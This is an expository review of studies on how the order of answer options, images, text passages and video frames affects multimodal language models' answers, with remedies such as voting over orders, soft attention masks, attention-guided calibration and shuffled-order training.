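Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, tested fourteen models on three sets of multiple-choice questions with images (MMMU, CVQA and MMBench). The models' predictions were sensitive to both the order of the answer options and the order of image and text. A benchmark that uses one fixed arrangement therefore measures both a model's ability and its response to these two arbitrary choices.

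Models from May 2026 were less sensitive to option order, but it still affected their answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* tried six orderings of the options for each question. At least one ordering changed the answer for 9% of questions with ChatGPT 5.5, 11% with Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% with Claude Opus 4.7. The average for all 18 models was 36%. Two of the three datasets contained only text, so these figures are not specific to questions about images.

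One result from Wei and colleagues' *Same Evidence, Different Answer* suggests that remedies developed for text may not work for visual questions. Asking Gemini-Pro 3.1 to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced changed answers from 30% to 18% on medical questions with shuffled text passages, but the rate stayed at 29% on visual mathematics problems with shuffled options.

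There is less direct evidence on image order for the leading proprietary models. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, shuffling all the text passages and images in a prompt changed whether the same three models' answers were judged correct on 24% to 26% of questions. This test did not isolate image order, and the study did not measure how often answers would have changed without shuffling. *OMHBench* (2025) reordered three kinds of input for Gemini 3 Flash and found that accuracy varied by 12.5 points on the most affected of several question types, and by less on the others.

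## The order in which several images are supplied

Many questions involve several images, such as which of four photographs fits a caption or whether two book covers belong to the same genre. The images must appear in the prompt in some order, and the causal mask lets the tokens of each image attend to earlier images but not later ones. Changing the order often changes the answer, even when the question has nothing to do with order.

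### How often shuffling changes the answer

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models (OpenFlamingo, Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave) and GPT-4o. They used four benchmarks and tried to keep only questions whose answers do not depend on image order, such as how two pictures differ. They ran each benchmark several times with the images shuffled, then compared the most and least accurate runs. Between these two runs, nearly 30% of answers differed for most of the open models and about 25% for GPT-4o. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on the BLINK benchmark ranged from 30% to 38% across runs.

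All four models are now old, and the figures may overstate the effect. The team did not report how many answers change when the order stays the same. They also included every question from one benchmark, Mantis-Eval, because they judged most of them to be independent of order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* later checked 70 of these questions and found that 52 refer to an image by its position, such as "the second image", so the right answer can change when the images move. Such questions cannot explain most of the effect, however. In a larger test of five open models, Tian and colleagues found that between 29% and 33% of answers changed on each of the four benchmarks, and the share was no higher on Mantis-Eval than on the others.

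After removing questions that mention position, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* tested six image orders on models from May 2026. Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer in at least one order on 10% of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 on 13% and ChatGPT 5.5 on 15%. The average for all 18 models was 24%. The leading models seem less sensitive to image order than GPT-4o was, since six orders give a model more chances to change its answer than two. However, the questions were different.

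Some of the remaining changes in answers are noise. On medical questions, Gemini-Pro changed 3% of its answers when the images were repeated in the same order, and the smaller Gemini-Flash 3 changed 10%. With different orders, the rates were 10% and 14%, so order accounts for about seven and four percentage points, respectively. Medical questions made up 195 of the 213 that remained after the check, and the rates could differ for everyday pictures.

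### Which positions work best

A changed answer does not show which images a model uses well, so Tian and colleagues designed a task in which the model answers the same question about every image. Given ten photographs and the question "how many cats can you find in these images?", it must reply with a list of ten numbers, which lets the team calculate accuracy separately for each position. They built 1,000 sets each of 5, 10, 15 and 20 images from a collection of questions about single photographs, and also tested four shuffled versions of each set.

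The open models did best on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 51.8% for the first image and 59.7% for the last. With twenty, it was 36.8% and 50.2%. Random guessing would score 34.5%, so the model was getting almost no information from the first image. GPT-4o did well at both ends of the sequence and worst in the middle. Tan and colleagues had reported a similar bias toward both ends.

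In this task, an image near the end of the prompt also has its answer near the end of the list. The model generates that answer with its earlier answers already in context, which may help it keep to the format or suggest a plausible number. Asking for the list in reverse order would separate the effect of image position from that of answer position, but the team did not do this.

Newer models strongly favored the start in a different task. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, studied systems that answer questions about a photograph by looking up text from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained one photograph and ten passages, one of which held the answer. The researchers moved that passage and kept the other nine in the same order.

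| Model | InfoSeek, passage first | InfoSeek, passage last | E-VQA, passage first | E-VQA, passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.6% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.1% | 22.2% | 59.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 35.5% | 65.6% | 47.4% |

InfoSeek and E-VQA are two sets of such questions. Accuracy was usually close whether the passage was in the middle or at the end. Only Qwen3-VL on E-VQA recovered at the end, by three points.

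Liu and colleagues also showed that these models are biased toward the first passage regardless of its content. They put the right passage last and arranged the wrong ones from least to most relevant. In 190 cases, Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong answer that appeared in one of the wrong passages. In 73 of these, the answer came from the first and least relevant passage, and in only 7 from the most relevant wrong passage, which was ninth. Moving the photograph to the end of the prompt did not reduce the advantage of the first passage.

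Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a third pattern in *Logit-Attention Divergence*. They showed LLaVA-OneVision eight photographs and asked it to give the number of the one that matched a caption. The correct photograph appeared equally often in each position, but the model chose the seventh 49% of the time and never chose the fourth. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the correct photograph was seventh and zero when it was fourth.

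### Why the patterns disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the open models favoured different positions on the same task. Liu and colleagues point to a similar difference in text-only work. On one set of questions, their three models all favoured the start, while an earlier study found that Llama-2-7B favoured the end. All these models share a causal mask, so, as with the grids of pictures, the mask cannot be the whole explanation.

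The tasks differ too. Liu and colleagues moved passages of text in a prompt with only one image, so their result may not hold for several images. Their models favoured the first passage by 16 to 26 points with an image and by only 5 to 7 points without one. But the text-only questions came from another dataset, which could also account for the difference.

Asking for the answer as a number may also affect the results. In the test with eight photographs, a habit of writing "7" would look the same as a preference for the seventh photograph. Some evidence suggests that such a habit contributes. Xian and colleagues looked at five examples in which the right photograph was fourth. The final token of the prompt gave most attention to the fourth photograph, but the highest-scoring answer was "3". The model had apparently located the right photograph and then favoured the wrong number. The cat-counting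 task and the Wikipedia questions do not ask for an image's number, so they cannot show this fault.

No study has tested the same models on all three tasks, so the bias of open models toward images supplied late is best read as a finding about a few older models on one task.

### When the answer should change

*Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answer when the order does matter. A model receives two photographs of the same indoor scene and must choose which of two descriptions fits the camera's movement from the first to the second. Swapping the photographs reverses the movement, so the model should switch to the other description. The team swapped 300 pairs without changing the rest of the prompt. GPT-5 did best, switching 59.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

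This figure is not comparable with the rates of changed answers above, because a model that ignored order completely would have a perfect score on the shuffled benchmarks and 0% here.

The low figure also has a simpler explanation than a preference for one position. With two options, a model switches only if it is right both times or wrong both times. If it is right with probability $p$ each time and its errors are independent, it switches with probability

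$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

GPT-5's F1 score on the full benchmark, which is similar to accuracy here, was about 0.65. Setting $p$ to this value gives 54.5%, not far below the measured 59.7%. Even a model that was right 90% of the time would switch in only 82% of cases. The test therefore mainly shows that GPT-5 was poor at judging camera movement, a task on which people scored 0.91. Deng and colleagues note that the models could state the order of a dog picture and a cat picture, so they had some information about order.

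### Averaging over several orders

The simplest remedy is to ask the question with the images in several orders and average the results. Suppose a model has to choose between images A and B. The content favours B by 0.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and whichever image comes first gains 0.5.

| | Log-odds for B | Probability of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
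| A first | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 43% | A |
| B first | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 67% | B |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.2 | 55% | B |

The model chooses whichever image comes first, but averaging over both orders cancels the first-position bonus and leaves the 0.2 that comes from the content. Dual-order decoding applies the same idea to placing an image before or after the question. Averaging requires the model's probabilities, because without them one answer is A, the other is B, and the two are tied.

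With more images, if each position adds a fixed bonus, the bonuses balance out when every image appears once in every position. Six images therefore require only six rotations rather than all 720 possible orders.

The cancellation fails if the bonus depends on the image. Let the first position add $b_A$ to image A and $b_B$ to image B, and let $c$ be the log-odds for B from content. The average is then

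$$\frac{(c-b_A)+(c+b_B)}{2}=c+\frac{b_B-b_A}{2}$$

If the first position adds 0.8 to A but 0.3 to B, B's average lead over A is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the model wrongly chooses A. Averaging also fails when order is part of the question. In the camera test, a perfect model would choose opposite descriptions for the two orders, and averaging its scores across them would leave it undecided.

Even when averaging over orders makes answers stable, it may not make them much more accurate. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* compared single answers with a majority vote over all possible orders, which took 2 to 24 runs per question. Across eight tests, two of which involved the order of images, voting changed three models' average accuracy by −0.3, +0.9 and −0.5 points. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, a vote over three orders raised accuracy by 1.9 points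 and a vote over six raised it by 1.1, mostly on text. When a model is right in fewer than half of the orders, voting makes its answer consistently wrong.

### Letting earlier images draw on later ones

Tian and colleagues traced the bias to the causal mask. They tested one version that blocked attention between images and another that let every image attend to all the others, including later ones, leaving the rest of the mask unchanged. On the task with a separate answer for each image, both changes made accuracy more even across positions but lowered it overall, especially when attention between images was blocked.

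The team concluded that the mask between images is the main source of the bias. The test shows that the mask matters, but lower overall accuracy could also explain some of the more even results, because a model that has lost much of its ability will do badly in every position, including those it used to favour.

Their remedy, soft attention (SoFA), is a compromise between the original mask and the fully open one:

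$$M_{\text{soft}}=(1-\sigma)\,M_{\text{causal}}+\sigma\,M_{\text{bidirectional}}$$

Each mask here contains a 1 where one token may attend to another and a 0 elsewhere, and the model multiplies its attention weights by these values. An image can therefore attend to earlier images at full strength and to later ones at a fraction σ of that strength. The team applied the new mask in every second layer and chose σ for each task using 32 examples.

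Across five open models and four benchmarks, SoFA lowered the average share of answers that changed from 30.8% to 10.3%. Average accuracy over the shuffled runs rose from 49.8% to 51.9%. The benefit was larger with many images. In a search through 100 images, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 55.1%, while with three it rose from 82.2% to 83.9%.

Choosing σ separately for each task could account for some of the improvement, but this does not seem essential. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models at different values of σ.

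| σ | BLINK | NLVR2, pairs of photographs | MVBench, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original mask) | 47.9% | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| 0.25 | 49.2% | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 36.6% |
| 0.75 | 49.6% | 86.8% | 35.1% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 85.4% | 34.2% |

A value of 0.5 improved on the original mask in all three cases and on the team's other three benchmarks. The best value was lower for video, where frame order carries information. SoFA needs no training, but it requires control over the model's attention layers, which users of proprietary models do not have.

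### Attention-guided calibration

Another approach corrects the model's answers without changing the network. PriDe, an earlier method for text, estimates how much a model favours each position on average and subtracts this from the scores. Xian and colleagues found that one fixed correction was not enough for LLaVA-OneVision, because its preferences depended on where the right photograph was. The model's scores for the eight answers looked almost the same whether the right photograph was sixth, seventh or eighth, and subtracting the same values from each set would leave them just as similar.

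Their method uses attention to estimate which correction to apply:

1. The program takes five questions with known answers and rotates the photographs until the right one has been in every position. It records $P_{\text{obs}}(j\mid i)$, the average probability of answer $j$ when the right photograph is in position $i$.
2. It estimates how much the content of the right photograph raises that photograph's probability, a factor γ, and removes it. What remains is $P_{\text{bias}}(j\mid i)$, the model's positional bias when the right photograph is in position $i$.
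3. For a new question, it measures how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each photograph, using the two layers that attend to the photographs most. It divides this by the attention that each position usually gets, which yields an estimated probability $\pi_k$ that the right photograph is in position $k$.
4. It then corrects the score of each answer:

$$\text{score}(j)=\log P(j)-\log\sum_k \pi_k\,P_{\text{bias}}(j\mid k)$$

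Suppose attention clearly favors position 4, so $\pi_4$ is close to 1, and the new question resembles the five examples. Then $P(j)$ is close to $P_{\text{obs}}(j\mid 4)$. The subtraction cancels almost everything except the factor γ for position 4, so the method chooses the fourth photograph. When attention clearly favors one position, the method therefore mostly follows attention instead of the model's own answer.

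The table gives accuracy with four photographs. The wrong photographs were random in the easy version and resembled the right one in the hard version.

| Model | Version | Original | PriDe | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Easy | 51.7% | 63.8% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Hard | 38.0% | 47.8% | 65.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Easy | 67.5% | 68.0% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Hard | 49.6% | 53.8% | 71.1% |
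| InternVL3-8B | Easy | 69.0% | 76.3% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Hard | 61.0% | 64.2% | 76.6% |

These are by far the largest gains of any remedy for image order. In the hard version, LLaVA-OneVision scored 64.4% when attention alone was used to choose the photograph, so about two thirds of its improvement came from attention. But attention also had a positional bias, and without the division in step 3, this method was right only 42.4% of the time, less often than the model's ordinary answers.

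The method adds little time with four photographs, taking 198 seconds instead of 167 to answer 1,000 questions. With twelve, it took 568 seconds instead of 393. Xian and colleagues showed that a single fixed correction is inadequate, but they did not compare the method with averaging over rotations. With four photographs, averaging would take four runs per question but would not require access to the model's attention.

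The gains were much smaller on most other tasks. In six tests where the answer was again one of the images, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.4% on detecting one kind of forged picture, but by only 0.9 to 6.5 points on the other five. The method can only help when the model attends to the right image but still answers incorrectly. It also does not apply directly to questions with free-form answers.

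### Reinforcement learning on shuffled images

Developers can also train a model on images in different orders. *PeRL* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It starts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses 22,000 training examples with several images and 36,000 with one.

For each example with several images, the program makes a second version with the images in a random order. If the new order changes the correct answer, the program changes the answer too, for instance from "the first image" to "the third image". The model writes six responses to each version. The program then calculates an advantage for every response, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

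$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all twelve responses. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and five of the six responses in the original order are correct, but only one of the six in the new order is. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Five of the six responses that training discourages come from the new order.

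Training used eight H100 processors. The table separates the effect of shuffling from that of reinforcement learning in general.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without shuffling | With one shuffled version | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Eval | 70.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| BLINK | 55.2% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| MMIU | 52.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

Shuffling added half a point on Mantis-Eval, equivalent to one question. Shuffling accounted for about half of the total gain on BLINK and nearly all of it on MMIU, the largest of the three benchmarks. Two shuffled versions worked slightly better than one on these benchmarks, but three removed most or all of the benefit. The number of responses per example stayed at twelve, so adding versions left fewer responses for each.

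The experiment measured accuracy but not how often answers changed after a shuffle. The extra accuracy could come from less positional bias or from more varied training examples.

### Shared positions with distillation

A more radical solution is to change the network so that it cannot detect the order of the images. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* first looked for the source of the problem by controlling position encodings and the mask separately. LLaVA-1.5 answered 75 questions, each with its four text options in all 24 orders, and gave the same answer in every order for 49.3% of the questions. Making only the position encodings independent of order lowered this share to 20.0%, and making only the mask independent of order lowered it to 26.7%. Making both changes raised it to 96.0%.

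Each change alone probably made things worse because the position encodings and the mask then implied different orders. The result suggests that both the mask and the position encodings matter, though the test used text options, not images.

The proposed method changes both. It starts every image at the same position number and processes each one without information from the others. The question comes after the images and is processed with information from all of them. In exact arithmetic, the order of the images then has no effect on the answer. In practice, reordering the images changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the small rounding differences occasionally change an answer. On the 75 questions with text options, more precise arithmetic removed the remaining changes.

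A model trained with ordinary positions may do worse with shared ones, so the researchers added a short period of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The original model answered 1,591 multiple-choice questions in their usual order, and the modified model learned, through small additions to its attention layers, to give the options the same probabilities. Text options shared positions during this training, but the researchers used the resulting model for images without further training.

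They tested it on 153 questions comparing two books and 1,000 yes-or-no questions about two images (POPE). Accuracy in the table is the average over both orders, and consistency is the share of questions that got the same answer in both orders.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, books | 74.8% | 84.3% | 92.2% | 100% |
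| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, books | 61.4% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, books | 52.9% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 77.8% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE | 66.3% | 74.8% | 81.5% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, POPE | 76.6% | 76.0% | 87.9% | 99.6% |

The method nearly eliminated answers that changed with image order, but this explains only a small part of the accuracy gains on the book questions. Qwen2.5-VL already gave the same answer in both orders for about 91% of these questions. On the other 9%, it was already right in one of the two orders, so making it right in both would raise average accuracy by less than five points. Accuracy rose by more than 25 points, and most of that increase came from the new positions and mask, before any distillation. Blocking information from passing between the two covers may have changed how readily the model judged two books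 to be different.

On POPE, by contrast, LLaVA's answers became far more consistent while its accuracy hardly changed, so its unstable answers must have become consistently wrong about as often as consistently right.

### Choosing a remedy

The researchers tested these remedies on different questions and models, so the gains in the table are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Runs per question | Preparation | Measured gain |
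|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over several orders | One per order | None | 1.9 points of accuracy with three orders, mostly on text |
| SoFA | One | 32 examples per task | Changed answers down from 30.8% to 10.3%, accuracy up 2 points |
| Attention-guided calibration | One | Five examples with known answers | 16 to 43 points when matching a caption to four photographs |
| PeRL | One | Reinforcement learning on 58,000 examples | 0.5 to 2 points more than the same training without shuffling |
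| Shared positions with distillation | One | Brief training on about 1,600 questions | Consistency of at least 98.8%, accuracy between −0.6 and +27 points |

Only voting and averaging work without access to the model's internals, and averaging still needs the model's output probabilities. For users of most proprietary models, the practical option is to repeat the question with the images in a different order. Two orders are enough to flag an answer that changes, which a person can then check. With an open model, attention-guided calibration has the strongest results for picking one image from a set, while SoFA suits a wider range of questions and needs little preparation. Shared positions are the best choice when consistency matters most and the task never depends on image order.

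Many questions do not meet that condition. A model with shared positions and no attention between images would give the same answer to both orders in the camera test, apart from rounding, so it would always be wrong for one of them. It also could not tell which image is "the second" unless each one had a written label. It would have the same problem with video frames and photographs sorted by date, where the order shows what happened first.

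SoFA is less drastic because it doesn't change the position encodings, but its results on video were best with only a small change to the mask. *PeRL* is the only one of these remedies that trains a model both to ignore order and to use it, because it updates the correct answer whenever reordering the images changes the answer. But it used GPT-4o to classify which questions depended on order, and each mistake would have rewarded the model for a wrong answer.

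## File order taken as evidence of time or class

When a question depends on order, the easiest source of that information for a model is the order in which the files arrive. Programs that extract frames from a video usually save them in time order under numbered names. Many datasets keep each class in its own folder, so a program that reads the folders in turn loads one class at a time, for example all the healthy scans before the diseased ones. Some file names contain the label, as in "tumour_012.png". Each of these practices lets a model answer correctly without using the image.

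### How storage order reaches a model

A vision-language model normally receives pixels and text, so a file name can affect its answer only if a program copies the name into the prompt or if the model works as an agent that can list the files itself. Storage order reaches the model more easily. If a program loads several images in file-name order and puts them in one prompt, the position encoding and the causal mask both carry that order, and labels such as "Image 1" often repeat it in the text.

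If the task is to put four frames in chronological order, and the program supplies them in their stored order, which is already chronological, the right answer is always 1, 2, 3, 4. A model can then score 100% by repeating the labels. File order can also reveal class. If a prompt contains five healthy scans followed by five diseased ones, a model can classify all ten by detecting where the change occurs. Presenting one scan per prompt removes this cue.

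Alphabetical sorting puts "frame_10" before "frame_2", so a program that doesn't account for this may supply video frames out of order. A model that treats position as time will then report the events in the wrong order.

Few studies appear to show directly that a vision-language model has exploited file names or the order of a stored dataset. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers rearrange the frames or pictures within a prompt and check whether the model's answer depends on their content or their order.

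### The direction of time in video

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, separates three sources that can determine which way a model says events ran:

- The usual course of events. Buildings normally go up, so a model may report construction even when the video shows the reverse.
- The position numbers that the position encoding gives the frames.
- The visual sequence, meaning what the frames show in the order supplied.

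Rahman tested seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, Molmo2 and PerceptionLM families, on two sets of questions about short videos. The table shows the main conditions for a video with four frames, numbered by their original order.

| Condition | Frames supplied | Written timestamps | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Reversed | 4 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
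| Reversed with timestamps | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Reversed with original positions | 4 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Mirror | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 4 3 2 1 |

The reversed condition is an ordinary video played backwards. Nothing in the input conflicts, so a model that can follow the video should report the reversed events.

In the condition that also reverses the timestamps, each frame keeps its original time, so the written times count down. This tests whether models can follow backwards events when the timestamps move with the frames. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 mostly could.

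In the critical condition, the frames run backwards but each keeps its original position number, so the visual sequence and the position encoding indicate opposite directions. The mirror condition keeps the frames in forward order and reverses the position numbers.

Rahman scored each answer twice, once against the right answer for the forward video and once against that for the reversed video. A fall in forward accuracy alone could mean either that the model followed the reversed frames or that the conflict confused it. The table gives results for the larger Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 models on two tasks. Guessing would score 25% on direction of motion and 50% on scene changes.

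| Task and model | Original video, forward answer | Reversed video, reversed answer | Reversed with original positions, reversed answer | Reversed with original positions, forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Motion, Molmo2-8B | 69% | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Scene change, Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Scene change, Molmo2-8B | 85% | 78% | 15% | 85% |

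The reversed video and the version with original positions differ only in their position numbers, yet this change switched most of Molmo2's answers from the reversed events to the forward ones. Molmo2 therefore infers order from position numbers, even when the frames and timestamps both indicate the opposite order. Qwen3-VL mostly followed the frames. Its scene-change results are easier to interpret than its motion results, because on the motion task it oddly did much better on reversed videos than on the originals.

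The mirror condition confirmed the difference on questions about gradual changes, such as a background changing colour. Reversing only the position numbers lowered Molmo2-8B's accuracy from 97.2% to 36.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 97.2% to 89.6%. When the frames were reversed and the position numbers were left unchanged, PerceptionLM fell between the two, giving the forward answer to about 71% of these questions, compared with 97% for Molmo2-8B and 55% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The 55% figure overstates Qwen3-VL-8B's use of position numbers, because a single frame is enough to answer many of the questions.

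The causal mask may explain part of this. Qwen3-VL applies it to image tokens and Molmo2 does not, so of the two, only Qwen3-VL can get frame order from the mask. But PerceptionLM has a causal mask too, and the three families differ in position encodings and training, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

The experiment also does not prove that Qwen3-VL detects motion directly. In the critical condition, its causal mask and the written timestamps both follow the frames' order of arrival, and the model could have used either to determine which frame came first. Position numbers also still matter inside the network. Rahman trained a simple classifier to read frame order from the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-4B, and its score rose from 0.27 at layer 3 to 0.84 by layer 20. This rise did not occur when the position numbers were reversed. However, the classifier had been trained on normal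 runs, so it could have missed frame order that the network represented differently in the reversed runs.

In ordinary use, the frame numbers match the loading order because the program numbers the frames as it loads them. Both model families then treat loading order as time order. When the same frames were supplied backwards, the two larger models reported the reversed events in 60% to 79% of cases. A model should treat a video's frames as being in time order, but this means that sorting the files incorrectly leads to a wrong answer.

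The order in which events usually happen also affected the models' answers. Rahman used 95 clips that one benchmark already supplies in reverse, and changed nothing else. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79% on the originals and 56% on the reversed clips. On the reversed clips, 75% of its errors matched the answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% expected from random errors. In one clip, reversed construction footage looked like a demolition, but the models said the building was going up. Molmo2-8B showed a similar preference, with 73% of its errors matching the forward version, so this preference cannot explain why the two families responded so differently to position numbers.

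Standard tests do not reveal where the models get the order of the frames from either. On one benchmark, seeing the whole video instead of a single frame raised average accuracy by 22 points for Molmo2 and 21 for Qwen3-VL. Shuffling the frames lowered it by 17 and 15 points. These results show only that the models need several frames and their order.

### When the usual course of events wins

Instructional videos give a model another way to answer without watching closely, because the steps usually have an obvious order. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three proprietary models videos with three to six events and asked them to list the events in the order shown, then rearranged the events and asked again. One video showed someone arranging stones and pine needles, lighting the needles and then looking at the ashes. When the team swapped the beginning and the end,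 GPT-4o gave the same order as before.

To measure how often this happens, they defined a biased ratio. It covers only videos that a model orders correctly in their original form and incorrectly after the rearrangement:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{videos in this group with the same answer both times}}{\text{all videos in this group}}$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 original videos right, but gets 38 of those 40 wrong after the events are reordered. If it repeats its original answer for 32 of the 38, the biased ratio is 32/38, or 84%. In the other six, it gives a different wrong order, which suggests confusion rather than a fixed expectation.

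The table gives results for the two collections of videos, MECD and HiREST.

| Model | MECD, original | MECD, rearranged | Biased ratio, MECD | Biased ratio, HiREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% | 83.5% |

These ratios are far too high to be coincidence. Three events have five possible wrong orders, so a model that picked one at random would repeat its original answer 20% of the time, and even less often for longer videos. The ratios don't cover the majority of videos, which the models got wrong even in their original order.

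The same models tracked order much better when the clips did not form a familiar sequence. Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips of simple actions to make a benchmark called VECTOR. With four clips, GPT-4o listed the actions in the right order in 80.0% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 78.0%, close to the 85% for people. With eight clips, the models scored 51.7% and 59.3%, and people 80%. On rearranged instructional videos, the models scored only about 2%. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because single actions are easier to recognise than the steps of one procedure, but the gap suggests that the models often gave the expected order when they could have used the order shown.

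The team also fine-tuned an open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on 120,000 detailed video descriptions and had it describe the events before answering. Its score rose from 23.0% to 41.7% with four clips, but only from 0.3% to 4.3% with eight. The three proprietary models are now old, so the high ratios may not hold for their successors.

### Putting shuffled pictures in order

Comics provide the clearest evidence that models answer from the order in which panels are supplied. *Order Matters: A Chinese Multi-Panel Meme Benchmark for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) collected 1,214 memes with two or more panels and asked models for the correct reading order. The table compares accuracy on about 250 memes whose jokes depend on panel order, with the panels in the correct order and then shuffled.

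| Model | Correct order supplied | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 73.0% |

The model that scored lowest on shuffled panels outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on correctly ordered ones. A model could score 100% on the correctly ordered panels by repeating the order it was given, so those scores are almost no evidence of whether it understood the joke.

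A simple calculation estimates how much repetition the gap implies. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which a model just repeats the supplied order, and $r$ its accuracy in the remaining cases. Then

$$A_{\text{correct}}=c+(1-c)\,r,\qquad A_{\text{shuffled}}=(1-c)\,r$$

so $c$ is the difference between the two accuracies. It comes to 88% for InternVL3.5, about 42% for GPT-5.5 and 17.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are upper estimates, because a shuffled joke may be harder to follow even for a model that looks carefully at every panel.

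The results on the full set of 868 order-dependent memes support this reading. Random orders were right 19.4% of the time, but InternVL3.5 scored 6.1% and GLM-4.1V 15.6%. A model that simply could not understand the panels should do about as well as guessing. Repeating the supplied order scored zero on the shuffled set, so frequent repetition would explain scores below chance. Accuracy was also lower on longer memes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 76.7% on those with up to six panels to 24.0% on those with more.

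A model can also default to a different order of labels. In *Order Matters: LVLMs as Judges for Temporal Reasoning in Image Sequences*, Ianaro and colleagues (2026) asked models to put ten sets of four historical images, labelled A to D, in chronological order. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to evaluate answers about images, returned D-C-B-A for eight of the ten sets. It got one set right, and the closely related LLaVA-OneVision got none. Gemma-4-31B got seven right and Qwen3.6-27B got three. Guessing would be right about once in 24 attempts.

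Ten sets are too few to rank the models, but the repeated D-C-B-A order is hard to explain except as a bias towards that sequence of labels. The task also mixes visual reasoning with memory, because a model that recognises a famous event may be able to date it without using any visible sign of age.

Models can also treat other cues as evidence of age. *Seeing Time* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on colour when they date photographs, instead of on chronological evidence such as changes in the design of objects. A lack of colour is a useful clue that a photograph is old, but it misleads a model when a recent photograph is black and white. Randomising the order of the images would not remove this shortcut.

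Ianaro and colleagues also tested whether models could choose between a correct series of cooking pictures and an altered one. With the best prompt, LLaVA-OneVision chose correctly 72% of the time when the altered series contained unrelated pictures, but only 55% of the time when it contained the right pictures in the wrong order. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 82% and 62%.

The team's results don't clearly support its claim that larger models do not solve the problem. Across both kinds of alteration, Gemma-4-31B was right in 91% of the cases where it gave a usable answer. It gave no usable answer in 1,622 of 4,200 cases, and counting those as errors would lower its score to 56%. Most of those errors would therefore come from the lack of a usable answer, not from choosing the wrong series.

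CHRONOSIGHT, a benchmark that Goswami and Deep (2026), in *Chronological Blindness*, introduced, tests time in five ways:

- putting four shuffled images in order
- placing one image at a stage of a process
- estimating the time between two images
- deciding whether a sequence runs forwards or backwards
- finding the image that does not belong

The best of eight open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 0.395, while people averaged 0.893. Random guessing would average about 0.32, only slightly below the best model, because a random ordering scores 0.5 and a guess on the forwards-or-backwards task is right half the time.

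Some of the failures had little to do with time. Several models scored zero on some tasks because the scoring program could not parse any of their answers. Training Qwen2.5-VL on just 151 examples of time estimation raised its accuracy on that task from near zero to 0.43. Goswami and Deep take this as a sign that the difficulty was partly in following instructions.

The images are also simple computer drawings in which, for instance, metal turns from silver to rust, a building gains floors or a crowd becomes denser. The program that draws them sets the correct order, which avoids labelling errors, but some processes have no natural direction. A crowd, for example, can shrink as easily as it grows. The benchmark mainly tests whether models can match regular changes in colour and shape to the order its designers chose.

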